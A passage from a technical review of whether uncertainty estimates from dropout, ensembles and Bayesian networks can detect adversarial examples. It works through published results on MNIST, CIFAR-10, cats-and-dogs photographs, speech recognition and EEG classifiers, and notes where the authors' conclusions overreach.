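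Attacked inputs can also lie on the data manifold. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) discusses a counterexample in which the data lie on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. Gilmer and colleagues, who built the counterexample, trained a network on 50 million random points from the spheres and still found adversarial examples when they searched only on the spheres.

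Stutz and colleagues did the equivalent for images by altering an image generator's inputs instead of the pixels. The resulting examples contain changes that look meaningful, such as a handwritten 8 that loses its tail, and were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues regard them as generalisation errors and report that training on them improves accuracy on clean images. There is no particular reason to expect a model's epistemic uncertainty to rise on such inputs, since they resemble its training data.

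More recent support for the off-manifold view comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers (its latent code) and reconstruct the image from it. Glazunov (2025) found in *Towards Robust Deep Learning* that adversarial examples, like inputs from outside the training distribution, tend to land in empty regions of the latent space. This suggests that attacked images are unusual in a way a model can detect. But an autoencoder learns to reconstruct images rather than classify them, so a classifier's uncertainty may not respond to the same differences.

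### Features that other models also use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*: attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget $\Delta$ allows:

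$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features help a network classify clean images, but an attacker can alter an image so that they point to the wrong class. Ordinary training favors any feature that helps classification, so networks learn these brittle features along with robust ones.

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class $t$, then relabelled the image as $t$. The new labels look wrong to a person. A fresh network trained only on these images nevertheless classified 63.3% of the untouched test images correctly when $t$ was random, and 43.7% when the original class determined $t$. Guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% result is stronger evidence because the visible content of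 the training images was consistently paired with a wrong label, so the network can only have learned the right classes from the perturbations.

Attacked images may still lie off the manifold, since a camera might never produce a picture of a dog with the faint features of a cat. But other networks trained on the same data have probably learned the same brittle features, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain why attacks on one network often fool others. If all the plausible models make the same confident mistake, their mutual information is zero, as for input C earlier, even if the image is far from the manifold.

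Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes the older view that they are bugs, cases where a network behaves oddly on inputs off the training manifold. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network with 100-step PGD and tested the successful attacks on four other networks that differed only in their random starts. Their score compares the four networks' average predictions for the original and attacked images, scaled so that 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a bug specific to the attacked network.

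At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs persisted at larger budgets when the target was an adversarially trained network, where 36.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at 8/255 and 3.5% did at 32/255.

Crawford and colleagues did not measure mutual information, but we can work out what their finding implies for an ensemble. With five networks and two classes, mutual information is 0.45 nats if one network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the other four give the correct class 0.99. It is zero if all five give the wrong class 0.99. An ensemble should therefore detect bugs, which are most common in weak attacks. At 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network also shifted the other networks' predictions. The networks may still disagree somewhat, because a score above 0.1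 doesn't mean that the attack fooled the others completely.

### An idealised model with no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith give conditions under which a Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over the posterior on its weights, would have no adversarial examples. They consider two classes and call a prediction confident if the averaged probability $\bar p$ of class 1 is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ might be 0.1. (This $\epsilon$ is a confidence margin, not the perturbation budget.) Their adversarial examples all receive confident predictions. Each is either a slightly perturbed version of an input that the model confidently assigns to the other class, or a meaningless image far from the training data.

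The conditions are as follows:

- **Invariance.** The model gives the correct class probability 1 on every training point and on every version of it produced by transformations that leave the label unchanged, such as small shifts of a photograph.
- **Uncertainty elsewhere.** Around each of these points is a ball in which the prediction stays confident. Everywhere outside the balls, mutual information exceeds $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction that gives one class $\epsilon$ and the other $1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.325 nats.

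The proof takes two steps. The model's output is continuous, so every training point does have such a ball, and no perturbation that stays inside it can change the predicted class. Outside the balls, predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information:

$$H(\bar p) \;\ge\; I(\omega; y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \;>\; H(\epsilon)$$

This puts $\bar p$ between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. The prediction is not confident, so the input does not count as adversarial.

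The proof is short because one of its conditions, high uncertainty everywhere outside the balls, comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith state that they do not prove that a model meeting the conditions exists. The proof also assumes that the training label is correct throughout each ball. Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example excludes an attacked image to which the model gives the wrong class with probability 0.6, although the image would count under the definition that requires only a misclassification.

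Without invariance, the result would be trivial, because a model that output "don't know" for everything except its exact training images would also have no adversarial examples, but it would be useless. On the two spheres, a Bayesian model with rotation invariance built in needs only one training point per sphere to classify both spheres correctly. Without that invariance, it would avoid adversarial examples by rejecting nearly every point it had not seen. Gal and Smith use this to answer the counterexample, since the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained had no such invariance. The answer works for spheres because the relevant transformations are known, but Gal and Smith concede that these are very hard to specify for photographs.

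The condition on uncertainty can fail even with exact Bayesian averaging. Gal and Smith note that for some architectures and prior assumptions, uncertainty may rise too slowly away from the data, or not at all. The work on brittle features suggests one way this could happen. If every network that fits the data relies on the same brittle features, mutual information stays low when an attacker changes those features, even if the average over networks is exact.

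Gal and Smith studied a nearly ideal model by sampling network weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which researchers regard as the gold standard for Bayesian networks but which is too slow for large ones. They also built a dataset in which they could calculate each image's probability. To build it, they trained a variational autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, placed a known density over the latent codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 samples into images. As an attack on an ordinary network proceeded, the probability of the attacked images fell on average. In a separate test on a grid of decoded images, the HMC network's mutual information was higher where the density was lower.

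They then attacked both networks with a momentum version of iterated FGSM. With a maximum perturbation of 0.1, the attack changed the label of 52% of images for the ordinary network and 14% for the HMC network. At 0.2, the figures were 97% and 32%. The average entropy of the perturbed images at 0.2 was below 0.1 for the ordinary network and above 0.5 for the HMC network, so the HMC network was uncertain about many of its mistakes.

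This is the best direct support for the claim about ideal models, but the HMC network was also more sensitive to random noise, which the success rates alone don't show. Noise of size 0.2 changed the label of 23% of images for the HMC network and only 3% for the ordinary one. Much of the HMC network's advantage is that a deliberate attack did little more damage to it than noise, which already did a good deal. The attack also drew new weights for every gradient, which makes the gradients noisy. Gal and Smith chose the momentum attack because it copes with noisy gradients, but an attacker who averaged many gradients at each step might have done better.

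### Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST

Smith and Gal tested whether uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout also change when an input leaves the manifold. They gradually turned one MNIST digit into another from a different class, along two paths. The first path blends the pixels, so the halfway image shows two faint, overlapping digits, unlike real handwriting. The second blends the digits' latent codes in an autoencoder and decodes the result, so the halfway image looks like a single digit that could belong to either class.

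Predictive entropy rose on both paths wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information had a clear peak in the middle of the pixel path but stayed roughly constant on the latent path. Across the halfway images for 3,000 random pairs, mutual information also separated pixel blends from latent blends, while entropy did not. For these inputs, mutual information estimated with dropout rises on images unlike the training data and stays low on images that are merely ambiguous, as the theory requires.

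However, a pixel blend is a much easier case than an attack. The halfway image can differ from either original by half the pixel range, and nobody has optimised it to produce a particular prediction.

The same paper decodes each point in a two-dimensional latent space into an image and maps dropout's mutual information for that image. Uncertainty is low near the training data, including at the borders between digit classes, and mostly high further out. But the map has "holes", areas far from any training data where the network is confident. One image decoded from a hole is a meaningless shape that the network confidently classifies as a 2. Gal and Smith made the same map with HMC and found no holes. At some points, mutual information was zero with dropout but positive with HMC.

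Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the way dropout approximates the posterior. The approximation incurs a large penalty for including weights that are unlikely under the true posterior and a much smaller one for leaving out likely weights, so it tends to settle around one good solution and miss others that would disagree with it far from the data. To address this, they train several dropout networks from different random starts and pool their predictions.

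Pooling filled some of the holes. In Gal and Smith's tests on MNIST, pooling four dropout networks also reduced the momentum attack's success rate from 37% to 26% at a perturbation of 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at 0.175. An ensemble of ordinary networks, which is closer to a standard deep ensemble, left more holes than the dropout ensemble. Smith and Gal caution that the pooled predictions match the true posterior only if that posterior consists of many separate solutions of about equal probability and training reaches all of them about equally often.

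The maps show that dropout uncertainty can be wrongly low far from the data, but they don't show that attacks land in those regions. The decoder produces every image on such a map, so the images form a two-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional space. If attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, as Stutz and colleagues found, most attacked images are not on the map.

### How a confident mistake lowers the score

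The bound that Gal and Smith's proof relies on is bad news for detection, because an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident also forces mutual information down. With two classes, the ceiling is:

| Averaged probability of the wrong class | Highest possible mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 |

A detector that flags inputs with uncertainty above 0.1 nats will miss every attacked image for which the averaged prediction gives a wrong class a probability above about 0.98. This follows from the formula, so it holds for exact Bayesian averaging as well as for dropout.

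Smith and Gal point out that standard attacks tend to lower entropy as a side effect, because they either reduce the probability of the current class or raise that of a target class. With two classes, lowering one probability raises the other, so an attack that continues far enough ends in a confident mistake. With more classes, an untargeted attack only has to reduce the probability of the correct class, and the remaining probability may stay spread over several wrong ones. The ceiling also depends on the averaged prediction, which can stay uncertain even when an attack computed on one network makes that network very confident.

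Mutual information can rise before it falls as an attack fools more networks. If an attack fools the five networks above one after another, mutual information starts at 0 nats with none fooled, then goes to 0.45, 0.62, 0.62, 0.45 and back to 0 with all five fooled. An attacker who uses the gradients of only one network will usually fool that network first. Uncertainty then keeps rising after the image crosses that network's decision boundary (the surface where its predicted class changes), and falls only once most of the other networks have changed their predictions too.

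How well uncertainty reveals an attack can therefore depend on when the attack stops. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) describes two versions of iterated FGSM. One stops as soon as the predicted class changes, and the other uses all its steps and pushes the input far beyond the boundary. Stopping early is more likely to leave the image where plausible models disagree, so a detector tested only on such attacks may look better than it is. Low accuracy also doesn't always mean high epistemic uncertainty, although the paper equates regions of one with regions of the other. In the example of the five networks, accuracy is lowest when the attack has fooled all of them, and by then the uncertainty is gone.

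Early measurements disagreed on whether attacks raise uncertainty. Li and Gal found that the predictive entropy of dropout networks, computed from ten passes per image, could separate attacked images from test images. But their attack lowered the highest class probability, which tends to produce uncertain predictions rather than confident mistakes. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) reports that a dropout network trained on MNIST stayed overconfident under FGSM attacks of various strengths. The paper measured only entropy, which is an upper bound on mutual information.

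Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, but it can rise while entropy falls. When Smith and Gal ran iterative attacks on a dropout network that classified photographs of cats and dogs, the attacked images tended to have lower entropy but higher mutual information than the untouched ones.

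## How well the scores detect attacked inputs

Attacked inputs are more uncertain than clean ones in some experiments and less uncertain in others. Much of the difference depends on where the attack stops and which network it targets. A detector can use either pattern, but its designer has to know which one to expect.

### Dropout variance and kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector from two scores. One is the softmax variance over 50 dropout passes. The other is a kernel density, which measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the network predicts for it:

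$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer, $X_t$ is the set of training images with the predicted label $t$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8 but leaves the image's activations far from those of real 8s, the density is low.

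Feinman and colleagues expected each score to detect attacked images that the other missed. An attacked image may land close to real examples of the wrong class, where its density looks normal. If it is also near the decision boundary, its predictions should vary across dropout passes. An image that lands near the wrong class but far from the boundary would be hard to detect with either score.

The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs. The attacks targeted only test images that the network had classified correctly, so the clean comparison images include no natural misclassifications. Each attacked image also had a counterpart with random noise equivalent in size to the attack perturbation.

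The attacks included FGSM and both versions of iterated FGSM, also called the basic iterative method (BIM). One version stops at the first misclassification, and the other runs all its steps. Two other attacks, the saliency-map attack and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, change a limited number of pixels by large amounts. The table shows the share of attacked images with higher dropout variance than their clean or noisy counterparts.

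| Attack | MNIST, vs clean | MNIST, vs noisy | CIFAR-10, vs clean | CIFAR-10, vs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM, stops at first error | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM, runs all steps | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Saliency map | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Noise also moves an image off the data manifold, so a score that measured only distance from the manifold should be about the same for the attacked and noisy versions. In four of the five rows, the attacked image usually had the higher dropout variance, so the variance must depend on something besides distance. That is probably closeness to the decision boundary, since BIM leaves the image right beside the boundary when it stops at the first error.

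The results for full-length BIM are hard to reconcile with the off-manifold argument. On CIFAR-10, it moved images an average $L_2$ distance of 2.14 from their originals, more than four times the 0.48 for the version that stops early. Yet 96% of the attacked images had uncertainty scores no higher than those of their originals. Feinman and colleagues conclude that attacks generally raise uncertainty, which is true of the other four attacks but not of this one.

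They then trained a logistic regression on the two scores to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones. Across all attacks, its AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, its best result on a single attack was 0.954, against full-length BIM, even though that attack had lowered the variance. The density score can explain this, because 98.8% of these images had a lower density than their originals. A logistic regression can also treat low variance as a sign of attack by giving variance a negative weight. So the 0.954 is good evidence that the combined detector worked on this attack, but it doesn't show that the attacked images had high epistemic uncertainty.

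### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal compared mutual information with entropy on larger photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. They computed each score from 20 dropout passes. The positive cases were attacked images, and the negative cases were random test images, some clean and some with Gaussian noise.

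The three attacks were a one-step fast gradient attack, the momentum version of iterated FGSM that Gal and Smith also used on MNIST, and BIM. Each had an $L_\infty$ budget of 5 or 10, presumably out of 255. The table gives the AUROC for flagging high-scoring images as attacked.

| Attack and budget | Mutual information | Entropy, dropout on | Entropy, dropout off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.728 | 0.071 | 0.322 |
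| Fast gradient, 5 | 0.557 | 0.426 | 0.439 |
| Momentum, 5 | 0.657 | 0.048 | 0.347 |
| BIM, 10 | 0.708 | 0.069 | 0.302 |
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.529 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| Momentum, 10 | 0.661 | 0.053 | 0.350 |

Unusually low entropy separated both iterative attacks from clean images much better than high mutual information did. An entropy AUROC of 0.071 means that the attacked image had the lower entropy in about 93% of pairs, so a detector that flagged low entropy would have reached 0.929. Against the momentum attack at budget 5, it would have reached 0.952. Smith and Gal's conclusion that only mutual information is useful for detection is right only for detectors that flag high scores.

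The gap is large in practical terms. If the scores for attacked and clean inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.728 would catch about 22% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while one with an AUROC of 0.929 would catch about 67%.

Smith and Gal suggest that entropy did badly because the dataset contains many images that the model finds ambiguous, which would cause false alarms. However, ambiguity alone can't push the AUROC this far below 0.5. The attacked images were also made from photographs in this dataset. If the attacks had left entropy unchanged, the attacked images would have been about as ambiguous as the clean ones, and the AUROC would have been near 0.5. (The noisy images in the comparison group might have shifted it a little.)

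The fast gradient attack was tested against the same kind of comparison group as the iterative attacks. If ambiguous clean images explained the iterative attacks' near-zero entropy AUROC, the fast gradient attack's AUROC should also have been close to zero, but it was 0.426. The iterative attacks must therefore have lowered the entropy themselves, a side effect that Smith and Gal point out in the same paper.

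Ambiguity still matters, because entropy must start well above zero to fall by much. Some of that ambiguity may have come from dropout rather than the photographs. Smith and Gal report that averaging over dropout passes made this classifier less accurate, possibly because the dropout rate was too high. Too high a rate would have spread out the predictions on clean images and left more room for an attack to lower the entropy. It would also help explain why the entropy AUROC for BIM was 0.071 with dropout and 0.322 without it.

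Mutual information tended to rise while entropy fell, so expected entropy probably fell even more. By the usual reading of these scores, the iterative attacks made the photographs less ambiguous to the network and made the predictions from its dropout samples differ slightly more.

Smith and Gal's design probably limited how high mutual information could go. They used dropout only in the part of the network they retrained, so all 20 passes received the same features from the earlier layers. If an attack made those features resemble the wrong class, every pass started from the same misleading features. Networks with independently learned features might have disagreed more.

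Neither score detected the fast gradient attack well. The attack changed the label of only 56% of images at budget 5, and Smith and Gal suspect that this low success rate is related to the difficulty of detecting it. When they removed the failed attacks, the AUROC for mutual information fell from 0.557 to 0.497, which is no better than guessing. The poor detection therefore does not seem to come simply from counting failed attacks as positive cases.

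Doubling the attack budget made little difference to detection either. The AUROC fell slightly for BIM and the fast gradient attack and was almost unchanged for the momentum attack. If mutual information measured distance from the manifold, we would expect a larger budget to make the attacks easier to detect.

### Speech recognition

High entropy was a very good sign of attack in a study of speech recognition. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a system that recognises spoken sequences of digits. A neural network assigns probabilities to 95 possible speech states at each time step, and a decoder turns the resulting sequence into digits. The attack used PGD to make the system output a randomly chosen digit sequence.

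Däubener and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three that each make several predictions: an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 samples, and a Bayesian neural network with five. They computed the entropy at every time step and used the highest value as the score for the whole recording.

The detector fitted a bell curve to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings and flagged any recording whose score was improbably high or low under that curve, so detection did not depend on attacks raising uncertainty. The test set contained another 1,000 clean recordings and 1,000 attacked ones. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC at a maximum perturbation of 0.05, then at 0.02.

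| Network | Entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 / 0.997 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.455 / 0.461 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.978 / 0.991 | 0.498 / 0.411 | 0.637 / 0.937 |
| Bayesian network | 0.988 / 0.998 | 0.794 / 0.462 | 0.667 / 0.489 |

The entropy of a single ordinary network's predictions detected the attacks about as well as any other score, so measuring disagreement between models brought almost no benefit. Mutual information beat entropy only for the ensemble at the larger perturbation, by 0.003, and for dropout mutual information was no better than guessing.

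The ensemble's mutual information gave a result of 0.993, while its variance gave 0.455 on the same recordings. Variance is little affected by disagreement about unlikely classes, and most of the 95 states are unlikely at any given moment. The bell curve may also fit one score better than the other. A poor result for softmax variance therefore doesn't show that mutual information would have failed.

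Entropy probably worked so well because an attacker who wants to plant a false sentence has to control the predictions over many time steps, while an attacker who targets an image classifier has only one prediction to control. One uncertain prediction is enough to raise the maximum entropy. Many of the attacks succeeded only in part. Against the three networks that provide several predictions, the recognised text matched the attacker's target with a word accuracy between 0.4 and 0.7.

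The system was also very small, with two hidden layers of 100 units and a vocabulary of ten digits. Däubener and colleagues suggest repeating the test on a large-vocabulary recogniser, where they expect the network types to differ more.

### Epistemic and aleatoric scores under five attacks

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the epistemic and aleatoric parts as separate detectors. They used 50 dropout passes and split the variance of each class label instead of the entropy:

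$$\underbrace{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}(1-p_{t,k})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{t,k}-\hat p_k)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part is again the softmax variance. For input A in the earlier table, where both models predict 50/50, the split gives 0.25 aleatoric and 0 epistemic. For input B, where the models confidently disagree, it gives 0.01 aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic. Tuna and colleagues averaged each part over the classes.

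They attacked convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. Besides FGSM, full-length BIM and PGD, they used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The negative cases were clean and noisy images. Each cell below gives the epistemic AUROC, then the aleatoric one. Budgets are fractions of the pixel range.

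| Attack | MNIST, 0.12 | MNIST, 0.30 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| BIM | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| PGD | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 |

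The epistemic score detected the Carlini-Wagner attack better than the aleatoric score in all six tests, including the two on Fashion-MNIST. That makes sense if the smallest successful perturbation leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where dropout samples disagree. The aleatoric score did slightly better in five of six tests against BIM and five of six against PGD. The two scores mostly differ by a few hundredths, so for these networks detection depended more on the attack than on which score was used.

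Tuna and colleagues ran BIM on one image with increasing budgets to show how uncertainty depends on attack strength. Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and entropy all peaked near the budget at which the predicted class changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. Consistent with this pattern, the epistemic AUROC for BIM on MNIST dropped from 0.93 to 0.60 at the larger budget.

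On CIFAR-10, detection performance rose from 0.82 to 0.89, probably because the detector was picking out images with unusually low uncertainty. Tuna and colleagues passed their scores to a logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples whether high or low values indicate an attack. Feinman and colleagues had found that full-length BIM rarely raised dropout variance above the original image's on CIFAR-10, and a larger attack budget would make the difference more pronounced.

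The results for another score, the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, also suggest a reversal. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.12, its AUROC was 0.33 against BIM and 0.69 against PGD, although the two attacks are nearly the same. Reversing the score's direction for BIM would change the 0.33 to 0.67. The ratio therefore probably separated attacked inputs from clean ones about equally well for both attacks, with the detector using the wrong direction for BIM.

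Tuna and colleagues added a "closeness" score to detect confident mistakes. They trained a second, smaller network to recover the correct class from the classifier's last hidden layer, using clean, noisy and BIM-attacked training images. The closeness score is the probability that the second network assigns to the classifier's predicted class. If the classifier labels a 3 as an 8 but the second network still recovers the 3, the score is low.

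Closeness worked best where the uncertainty scores were weak. Against BIM on MNIST at a budget of 0.30, it reached 0.98, compared with 0.60 for epistemic uncertainty. It did badly at small budgets, where many attacks fail to change the prediction and the two networks agree. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.53 to 0.55.

On CIFAR-10, combining all the scores gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 against DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and, at the larger budget, BIM. Tuna and colleagues overstate the result when they describe scores of up to 99% "regardless of the attack algorithm", because the combined detector reached only 0.71 and 0.72 against FGSM on CIFAR-10. The high figures also depend partly on training with attacked images, for both the closeness score and the logistic regression.

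### When a detector learns the wrong direction

In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chen and Wu (2022) tested a trained detector on a different attack. They used dropout variance to detect attacks on classifiers of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp. In one dataset, the classifiers had to tell whether a person had just received good or bad feedback.

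On this dataset, detectors trained and tested on FGSM had AUROCs of 0.918 to 0.997 across three network designs. They did as well or better against PGD without retraining, but ranked Carlini-Wagner attacks in the wrong order:

| Network | Trained on Carlini-Wagner | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.704 | 0.308 |
| DeepCNN | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| ShallowCNN | 0.749 | 0.252 |

Both columns give the AUROC against Carlini-Wagner attacks. The two figures in each row add up to almost exactly 1, as expected if the detectors ranked the recordings by the same score in opposite orders. A logistic regression with one input can affect the ranking only by determining whether high or low values come first. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner must therefore have moved dropout variance in opposite directions.

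FGSM was probably the attack that lowered uncertainty. Its perturbations were around ten times larger than Carlini-Wagner's in $L_2$ norm, and with only two classes, moving an input far past the decision boundary tends to produce a confident mistake. If so, the AUROC of 0.997 came from attacked recordings having unusually low uncertainty, whereas the off-manifold argument implies that their uncertainty should be unusually high.

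Chen and Wu also tested attacks computed on a substitute network, for an attacker who cannot see the target network's weights. Detectors that used dropout variance and were trained on these attacks had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.71. Some of the attacks had failed to fool the target, which would make the attacked inputs as a group harder to tell from the clean ones.

### Ensembles with one attacked member

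In the 2025 version of their paper on the nine uncertainty measures, Schweighofer and colleagues tested deep ensembles in which the attacker targeted only one member. Each ensemble had ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or Tiny-ImageNet. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The negatives were test images that the targeted member classified correctly, and the positives were only the attacked versions that fooled it.

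The ensemble's predictive entropy, expected entropy and other measures of total uncertainty across the ensemble detected FGSM attacks best. The epistemic measures did worse, which surprised Schweighofer and colleagues. Against PGD, the epistemic measures did best. Both attacks raised the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, though PGD raised it only slightly. The attacked member's own entropy rose under FGSM but fell under PGD.

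The reversal makes sense if a one-step attack leaves every network unsure, while an iterative attack makes one network confidently wrong and leaves most of the others confidently right. The table illustrates this with invented predictions for ten networks and two classes, and its last four columns are in nats.

| Image | Attacked member's prediction for the wrong class | The other nine | Attacked member's entropy | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
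|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and clear | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Clean but ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| After FGSM | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.007 |
| After PGD | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.344 | 0.051 | 0.293 |

After FGSM, predictive entropy is more than double that of the ambiguous clean image, but mutual information is only 0.007 because all ten networks are similarly unsure. The networks also disagree a little on real clean images, so this value would not stand out. After PGD, predictive entropy is about the same as for the ambiguous clean image and expected entropy is slightly lower than for the clear one, so only mutual information separates the attacked image from both clean ones.

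Real attacks also affect the other members somewhat, so they will produce a less sharp contrast. But the example reproduces every change that Schweighofer and colleagues observed, including the fall in the attacked member's entropy. It also suggests that FGSM produces something closer to a blurred or unfamiliar image than to a confident mistake. In the researchers' separate tests on unfamiliar datasets, total and aleatoric measures likewise beat the epistemic ones in 15 of 16 pairings.

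The target of the attack also helps explain why these results differ from those on cats and dogs. An iterative attack lowers the entropy of the prediction it optimises. Smith and Gal attacked the dropout network whose entropy they measured, and that entropy fell sharply. Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one member of an ensemble. That member's entropy fell, but the nine other networks, which were trained separately, kept the average prediction from becoming confident. Dropout samples are less independent than separately trained networks because they share most of their weights, so an attack on the full network is likely to affect most of them in the same way.

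Schweighofer and colleagues also tried flagging low uncertainty as a sign of PGD, and the attacked member's own entropy became the best score. They warn against relying on it, because this detector uses the knowledge that the attack made that network very confident. An attacker could defeat the detector by adding a constraint that keeps the entropy close to its original value. Stopping the attack at the first misclassification may be an even simpler way to evade it, since Feinman and colleagues found that this usually raised dropout variance.

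They expect an attack on the averaged prediction to give fairly similar results, because adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks. This may not hold for the epistemic scores, which were high under PGD because some members still disagreed with the attacked one. An attack on the average would target those members too.

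## Telling attacks apart from natural errors

A deployed detector also receives clean images that the model misclassifies. If those images score as high as attacked ones, a high score means the prediction is doubtful, but not that somebody has tampered with the input.

### Five groups of inputs

Uncertainty theory makes a prediction for each group of inputs that a detector may receive:

| Group | Example for a digit classifier | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
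|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | A neat 7 | Low | Low |
| Natural error, ambiguous input | A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 | High | Low |
| Natural error, rare input | A 7 in a style with few training examples | No clear prediction | High |
| Outside the training distribution | A picture of a shoe | No clear prediction | High |
| Attacked | A neat 7 altered to get the label 1 | No clear prediction | High, if the off-manifold argument holds |

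If mutual information works as Smith and Gal intend, it distinguishes attacks from natural errors on ambiguous inputs. But rare inputs, inputs from outside the training distribution and attacks should all have high epistemic uncertainty, so even a perfect measure of it would not tell them apart.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) builds this overlap into its definitions. It calls an input out-of-distribution if the training data represented it too poorly for the model to generalise, and counts both corrupted and adversarial images as examples. An input is truly ambiguous if more than one class has a positive probability, regardless of what a model predicts. If an attack on an image of a 7 stops just past the decision boundary, the image isn't ambiguous by this definition, but the model may still give it a prediction near 50/50, as it would for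 an ambiguous digit. After a longer attack, the model may be as confident as it is on a neat digit. Attacked inputs can therefore look like any of the other four groups.

The natural groups also overlap. Weiss and colleagues inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest predictive entropy by eye and selected only 18 as ambiguous. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that were hard for the model to classify. Ambiguous images also tend to be rare, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic and aleatoric scores are both low when all the plausible models make the same confident mistake.

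### What most detection tests leave out

The tests by Feinman and colleagues and by Schweighofer and colleagues did not compare attacks with natural errors, because both used only images that the network had classified correctly. Feinman and colleagues also included noisy images, but the network would misclassify few of them.

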